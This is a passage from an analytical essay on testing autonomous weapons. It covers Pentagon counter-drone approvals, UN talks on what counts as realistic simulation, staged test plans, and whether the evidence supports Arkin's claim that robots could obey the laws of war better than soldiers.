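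The Pentagon has meanwhile sped up approvals for weapons that defend against drones. A memo signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews of these systems within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials are to grant interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and to reuse another service's test results for commanders who face the same threat. The Pentagon issued a corrected version in November, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026), so some details may have changed.

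A drone defence with a clean test record over a desert base may still be dangerous over a crowded city, where a missed shot could land on somebody's home. We could learn little about that danger from the desert tests, even if the enemy drone were the same. Reusing test results does save effort when the conditions match, and there are good reasons to move quickly, since soldiers may die while they wait for a defence.

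### What counts as realistic in the UN talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The experts' draft of December 2025 recommended testing, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". The chair later proposed dropping "realistic", partly because delegations disagreed about what the word meant.

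According to the automatic transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), Russia suggested the phrase "simulations in the operational environment". The chair had already explained that the existing wording was meant to keep battlefields from becoming testing grounds, and Brazil warned against changes that might suggest testing in real operations. The ICRC proposed simulations that represent the expected operational environment as far as feasible and can assess the weapon's performance there. Singapore and Panama supported this proposal.

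The ICRC's proposal is the clearest because it specifies what a simulation has to resemble. A simulator with visually realistic streets could still fail that standard if the streets were empty and the weapon's users expected to fight in a crowded town.

The delegations also disagreed about how much simulation could achieve. Ireland said that virtual tests alone would not be enough, while the United Kingdom argued that they might not always be necessary if other methods could establish how a weapon would perform. These claims are compatible, since a simple weapon might need only range tests while a complex one would need simulation as well. The United States wanted testing to assess how reliably a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, but opposed any abstract duty to understand the weapon.

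The chair's text no longer referred to "variable" environments. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security pointed out that a state might therefore comply after testing in a narrow range of places, a problem also evident in the statistics above. They suggested "representative and anticipated" environments instead.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, was more sceptical. In *Box IV* (2026), its statement to the March session, it warned that realistic simulations could only indicate how "simpler, deterministic" weapons would behave. This is partly right. A system that fails at random can still be tested, because the formula for clean trials applies to it. The bigger difficulties are that a complex system responds to more features of a scene than testers can list, and that a system that keeps learning may no longer be the one they tested.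 The experts' draft partly addresses the problem of learning by recommending that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in *Known Unknowns* (2021) that flawed or unfamiliar data could cause failures that testers can expect in general but can't predict individually.

None of this wording is yet a treaty obligation. In November 2026 the Convention's members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted that the members had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, so a better test would not resolve all its objections.

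### From the simulator to monitored use

No institution has published a complete test plan for a governor, but the requirements above suggest a sensible order.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Faults in the rules, and scenes in which perception fails | Whether real scenes produce the same results |
| Instrumented range | Errors from real cameras, weather, links and weapons | How frightened civilians and a determined enemy behave |
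| Unarmed flights over the intended area | Mistakes amid ordinary life, and how common difficult scenes are | The effects of an attack, and how people react to an armed drone |
| Limited, monitored use | Actual harm, operators' decisions and enemy reactions | How the system would perform in other places or after an update |

On an instrumented range, testers can put a satellite tracker on every person and vehicle, so they know the ground truth almost as well as they would in a simulation. They can light smoke generators, cut the radio link and ask volunteers to surrender while the drone carries dummy weapons. Each flight can also help validate the simulator if testers keep enough data to recreate the flight. Brutzman and colleagues recommended in 2021 that the Navy archive a robot's mission orders, tracks and sensor records together so that researchers could replay real tests virtually. They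 warned that experiments would otherwise be unrepeatable.

In the unarmed flights, the drone records which people it would have attacked. It might observe civilians 30,000 times in a few weeks, but those observations would not be independent if it watched the same farmers every day. Analysts would also have to establish who each person really was, and some cases would stay unresolved. Leaving those cases out could make the drone look better than it is, because the people analysts find hardest to identify may also be the ones the drone gets wrong.

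CNA recommended a "crawl-walk-run" approach, which starts with easier missions and environments, where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as underwater or in air defence, and uses the lessons to judge whether a weapon is suitable for harder ones. A system that completes all four stages at sea should therefore go back to the range before anyone uses it in a town.

CNA also argued that testers should count inadvertent attacks as well as broken rules. It cited an early study in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary ones, although they were never at fault. The self-driving cars obeyed the traffic rules but did not anticipate bad human drivers.

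The law has no exception for trial attacks, so the legal review has to come before monitored use, and every strike must meet the usual legal standard. Commanders should decide in advance what would make them stop using the weapon, because after months of success they may be inclined to explain away a bad strike.

They also need investigators who look for harm after attacks that seemed to go well. If investigators would discover a share d of unlawful attacks and find none in n independent attacks, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(n × d). For 1,000 attacks, that bound is 0.3% if investigators would discover every unlawful attack, and 1.2% if they would discover only a quarter of them.

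## Do the demonstrations support the claim that robots could comply better than soldiers?

An upper bound on a robot's failure rate doesn't show whether that rate is acceptable. Arkin proposed comparing it with the record of human soldiers. He told *The New York Times* in November 2008 that his "research hypothesis" was that intelligent robots could behave more ethically on the battlefield than people currently do. In his later essay on the case for ethical autonomy, he wrote that he didn't expect robots to be perfectly ethical, but was "convinced" that they could do better than soldiers.

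The hypothesis is therefore a claim about two numbers:

robot's rate of violations < soldiers' rate of violations, under comparable circumstances

A test of the robot alone can supply only the first number, however good the test is.

### Why a robot might do better

Arkin gave six reasons why robots could comply better than soldiers. Two of them, better sensors and faster data processing, depend on technology he expected in the future. The other four concern human weaknesses that a robot need not have.

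A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger. It could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin believed this tendency contributed to the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report any violations it saw, and its presence might discourage soldiers from committing them.

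The last reason supports putting cameras on robots but not weapons, since an unarmed robot could watch soldiers just as well. The point about scenario fulfilment is also weaker than it looks, because software can ignore contradictory evidence too if nobody has programmed it to treat that evidence as relevant. It was a person who noticed the push-ups on the hilltop in Afghanistan.

The points about fear and self-protection are strong for a ground robot that replaces an infantryman in a street battle. They are weaker for the drone in the 2009 missions, because the human alternative is a crew at a distant base who are in no danger either. Arkin noted that abuses had occurred with human operators in charge of Predator and Reaper drones, and he worried that distance allowed people to kill without regret. Because drone crews have different weaknesses, a study of frightened soldiers would be a poor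 guide to how they behave.

### The Army's survey in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers came from *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), an Army team's report on the mental health of American troops. According to an Army press release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), the team interviewed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between August and October 2006 and held focus groups. Commanders in Iraq had asked the team to examine ethical behaviour for the first time so that the Army could improve its training.

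Arkin listed 12 of the findings, including these:

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for unnecessarily damaging or destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
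| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Seventeen percent of the troops agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, and well over a third thought torture should be allowed in some circumstances.

These answers are disturbing, but most of them concern attitudes. The main figure about conduct is that roughly 10% reported mistreating non-combatants, defined as unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging their property. A drone would have a perfect record on the first part of that measure only because it can't hit or kick anyone. None of the findings gives the share of decisions to fire that were unlawful, which is the number needed to test the hypothesis.

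Officials said they had surveyed the units with the most exposure to combat, according to HuffPost, so the figures probably overstate the problem for the Army as a whole. But people may not admit to abuse, even in a survey.

The best support for Arkin's claim is the survey finding that troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating non-combatants as those with low levels. Heavy combat may lead to both anger and mistreatment, so the survey can't show that one caused the other, but it is plausible that anger contributed.

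Other writers have gone further than Arkin in overstating what the figures show. *Warfare* (2026) uses them to argue that autonomous weapons might be more transparent than soldiers, and says that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines "would not report" a comrade. The survey found only that these respondents did not agree that they would report him, and some of them may have been undecided.

Arkin also cited a sociological study of the Vietnam War. It found that all the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or assisted in the murder of non-combatants. These figures don't give a rate of violations either, because they count witnesses as well as killers. A single murder in front of 30 men could add 30 people to the total.

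Arkin's list of reasons why civilians die in war includes some that don't involve soldiers losing control, such as ethnic cleansing, collective punishment and the belief that killing civilians is strategically useful. Arkin wrote that such thinking is alien to AI, but a government that wants civilians dead could order its robots to kill them and remove the constraints that forbid it. The prototype requires two people to authorise changes to those constraints, which is little protection if both obey the same government.

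### What a fair comparison would need

To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to put people and robots in the same situations and score them the same way. Police researchers already use a suitable scoring system. Nine of the 15 studies reviewed in *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of eye-tracking research, sort each decision into one of four categories: correctly shooting, correctly holding fire, wrongly shooting and wrongly holding fire.

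A test should measure both unlawful attacks and failures to carry out lawful ones, because a robot that never fires commits no violations. For example, a test might contain 100 scenes in which an attack would be lawful and 100 in which it would be unlawful.

| | Unlawful attacks | Lawful targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 6 | 10 |
| Robot A | 2 | 8 |
| Robot B | 2 | 60 |

Robot A is better on both measures. Robot B is safer for civilians but misses most of its targets, so a commander might refuse to use it. Arkin hoped to save civilians "ideally without erosion of mission performance", which only Robot A would achieve.

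Soldiers also fail to fire at lawful targets. Arkin cited interviews with 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, in which only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have since disputed these figures, but researchers running a new test could count the lawful targets that people didn't fire at.

They would also need to measure how bad each violation was, since an attack that kills 30 civilians is worse than one that kills one. Drinkall used the non-combatant casualty value, a U.S. military threshold for acceptable civilian harm. Applying one such number to both sides would be clearer than the prototype's "low" and "medium".

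It is harder to decide what information the soldiers and the governor should each receive. If the soldiers got the same information as the governor in the cemetery mission, they would read that the target was near a cultural landmark and that the rules prohibited attacking such targets. Almost anyone would then hold fire. People's mistakes in war come largely from what they fail to see or misunderstand under pressure, and a list of true statements removes both problems. The governor could therefore do little better than the soldiers in such a test.

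Alternatively, each side could use its own equipment, with a crew watching video and a robot relying on its sensors and software. This would test Arkin's hypothesis, since he expected much of the improvement to come from better sensors. The human side should also include the commander and any legal adviser who would normally take part. Otherwise, the robot would be compared with a weaker team than the one it would replace.

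Such a test is practical. In *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, researchers put civilians and cadets in charge of a simulated armed drone. In some missions, participants learned after launching a missile that its five targets were friendly soldiers, and had ten seconds to decide whether to redirect it, which would kill one other person. This was a moral dilemma, so researchers can't score the results as lawful or unlawful, but they could use a similar simulator for the funeral and the convoy.

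They would need many scenes. Suppose soldiers attack unlawfully in 2% of the scenes where they should hold fire, and the robot does so in 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent scenes for each side would have to be about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

### The missing soldiers of 2009

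Arkin's group did not test whether human participants would attack in the cemetery or convoy scenarios. The closest thing to a control was the behavioural controller running without the governor and set to attack every enemy it identified. The cemetery mission shows that the governor improves on this controller, but no army trains its soldiers to attack every enemy they identify.

The real commanders in 2006 are a better comparison. Like the governor, they held fire, but they also had to work out from the video that the men were in a cemetery. The one case with a human record therefore provides no evidence that the governor does better than people.

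Arkin and colleagues made one direct comparison in their 2012 paper, writing that the governor's design ensured that it evaluated more options than "a typical soldier" normally might. This is plausible for bomb release positions, since a computer can check thousands of them. But the group hadn't measured how many options a soldier or a drone crew considers, and in the convoy mission the program stopped before evaluating the missiles.

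### How often people shoot the wrong person

Other researchers have tested people in shooting simulators, and their results give a rough idea of what a robot would have to beat.

In *Examining cognition in action*, Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues (2025) tested American soldiers from 45 squads in two rounds. The soldiers carried imitation rifles and saw life-size pictures for one second each. They were supposed to shoot the 25 figures who pointed a weapon at them and spare the five who were unarmed. On average, they shot 29% of the unarmed figures in the first round and 22% in the second.

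*Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which 79 soldiers had to tell friendly troops from enemies by their camouflage. The soldiers shot 11–12% of the friendly figures when the patterns were clear, and 27–29% when the researchers had blended the two patterns.

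Tests with live actors and other groups of people also produced many errors. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, all 24 participants shot an armed attacker, six shot an aggressive but unarmed person, and two shot a passive, unarmed person. In *A Reasonable Officer*, about 20% of police participants shot a bystander who suddenly pointed a phone at them. Community volunteers in a Marine Corps simulator fired on someone harmless in about 20% of the ordinary scenarios, according to *Heart rate of fire*.

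People's results in these tests look bad, and a machine might well do better, but researchers designed the tests to be difficult. In the picture drill, five out of six figures were hostile and people had only a second to react, which encourages them to fire. The American military watched the men at the Afghan funeral for far longer, so we can't use the drill's 29% error rate to estimate how often a drone crew would attack the wrong people.

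The tests also don't measure compliance with the laws of war. Whether someone is armed doesn't settle whether they are a lawful target, because an enemy soldier can be a lawful target while unarmed and an armed man may be a civilian guarding his shop. None of the tests required people to judge whether a building was protected or how many civilian deaths would be excessive.

Training can also change the human baseline. Police cadets in *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* made the correct decision 67–68% of the time before training. Afterward, one group reached 88% and another, which had practised controlling its gaze, reached 96%. A robot that outperformed the cadets before training might do worse than the same cadets after it. However, more training doesn't always help. In *A Reasonable Officer*, each additional level of training raised by 37% the odds of shooting a person who held a knife and was threatening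 only self-harm.

Cantelon and colleagues' results partly support Arkin's argument that a robot can wait before firing. When the camouflage was ambiguous, the soldiers became more inclined to shoot. A governor with a high threshold for certainty would have held fire, sparing the friendly troops but also the enemies in ambiguous camouflage, about 80% of whom the soldiers shot.

The same experiment provides little evidence about fear. In one condition, the soldiers received a mild electric shock whenever they made a mistake, and this had no detectable effect on how often they shot friendly figures. But their average anxiety stayed in the range that psychologists classify as none or low, which is very different from the state of a soldier who has just seen a friend die.

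### What the prototype justified

Arkin's claims about the evidence were more cautious than his convictions. In the essay, he called his group's first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" and wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether the project would succeed. Schneier shows in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* that Arkin had already used the words about major revision in a technical report that came out before the prototype, so the demonstrations evidently didn't lead him to drop the warning.

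The group described its governor scenarios as a way to evaluate feasibility and its guilt adaptor as "proof of concept only". In his essay, Arkin bases the hypothesis that robots could comply better than soldiers on expected advances in technology and on soldiers' failings. He likewise doesn't present the simulated missions as proof of it.

Critics including Sharkey, Human Rights Watch and the philosopher Andreas Matthias thought the claim went further than the evidence. On the evidence available in 2009 they were right, because testing a component that is given correct facts can't show that a complete robot would outperform soldiers who have to find those facts themselves.

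But the lack of evidence for Arkin's hypothesis doesn't show that it is false. Human Rights Watch's robot sentry and frightened mother are hypothetical examples and, like the cemetery mission, don't provide a violation rate for robots. Critics have a strong case for caution because an untested weapon could kill many people, but they haven't shown that robots could never comply better than soldiers.

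The answer may also depend on where the robot fights. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains was stronger than critics usually acknowledged. A machine that hunts submarines in the open ocean, for example, needs to recognise far fewer kinds of objects than one that patrols a market, and will meet far fewer civilians. It could plausibly comply as well as a human crew there, but that would not show that a robot could do so in a town. Sparrow still thought there was an ethical objection to such machines even where they worked well.

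### Objections that better results can't answer

The objection that robots can't distinguish civilians from fighters can be tested. If a robot made fewer errors than trained crews across a representative set of scenes, including some with an active enemy, critics would have to give up that objection for those conditions.

In their 2012 paper, Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that some people might see a robot's lack of compassion as a serious deficit. They contended that the laws of war already contain much of this compassion, so a robot that strictly obeyed them would in effect show it towards civilians and the wounded. Human Rights Watch later argued that robots would lack the emotions that can stop soldiers from killing civilians. Researchers could test only part of this disagreement, by counting how often emotions lead people to commit violations and how often they prevent them.

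The law is only a minimum, though. A soldier may pity an enemy conscript who is washing in a river and let him live, although attacking him would be lawful. The governor has no rule for mercy, and an obligation such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged" does not allow it. In the scoring system above, the soldier's decision would count as a missed lawful target. Before researchers could say who had performed better, they would have to decide whether to treat that decision as an error, and they could not determine this from the results.

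Responsibility is a different problem, because a court can't punish a machine for a war crime. Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, and a machine doesn't have one. *Warfare* describes the fear that this gap could encourage lawlessness, but also suggests that it may make more sense to blame the person who chose to use the weapon. A low rate of violations would make the problem less frequent, but legislators and courts would still have to decide who should answer for the violations that occurred.

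Sparrow's remaining objection is that letting a machine choose whom to kill may fail to respect the enemy's humanity, even if the target is lawful and no civilian is hurt. The strongest version of this argument depends on whether the robot itself does the killing or is only a tool that people use to kill. Sparrow acknowledged that if it is a tool, the objection rests more on social conventions about what respect requires, but he still favoured a prohibition.

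Someone who accepts this objection can agree that robots would kill fewer civilians and still want the robots banned. Arkin would regard the lives saved as a reason to use them. Even if a perfect experiment established how many lives robots would save, the two sides would still disagree about whether that justified letting a machine choose its targets.
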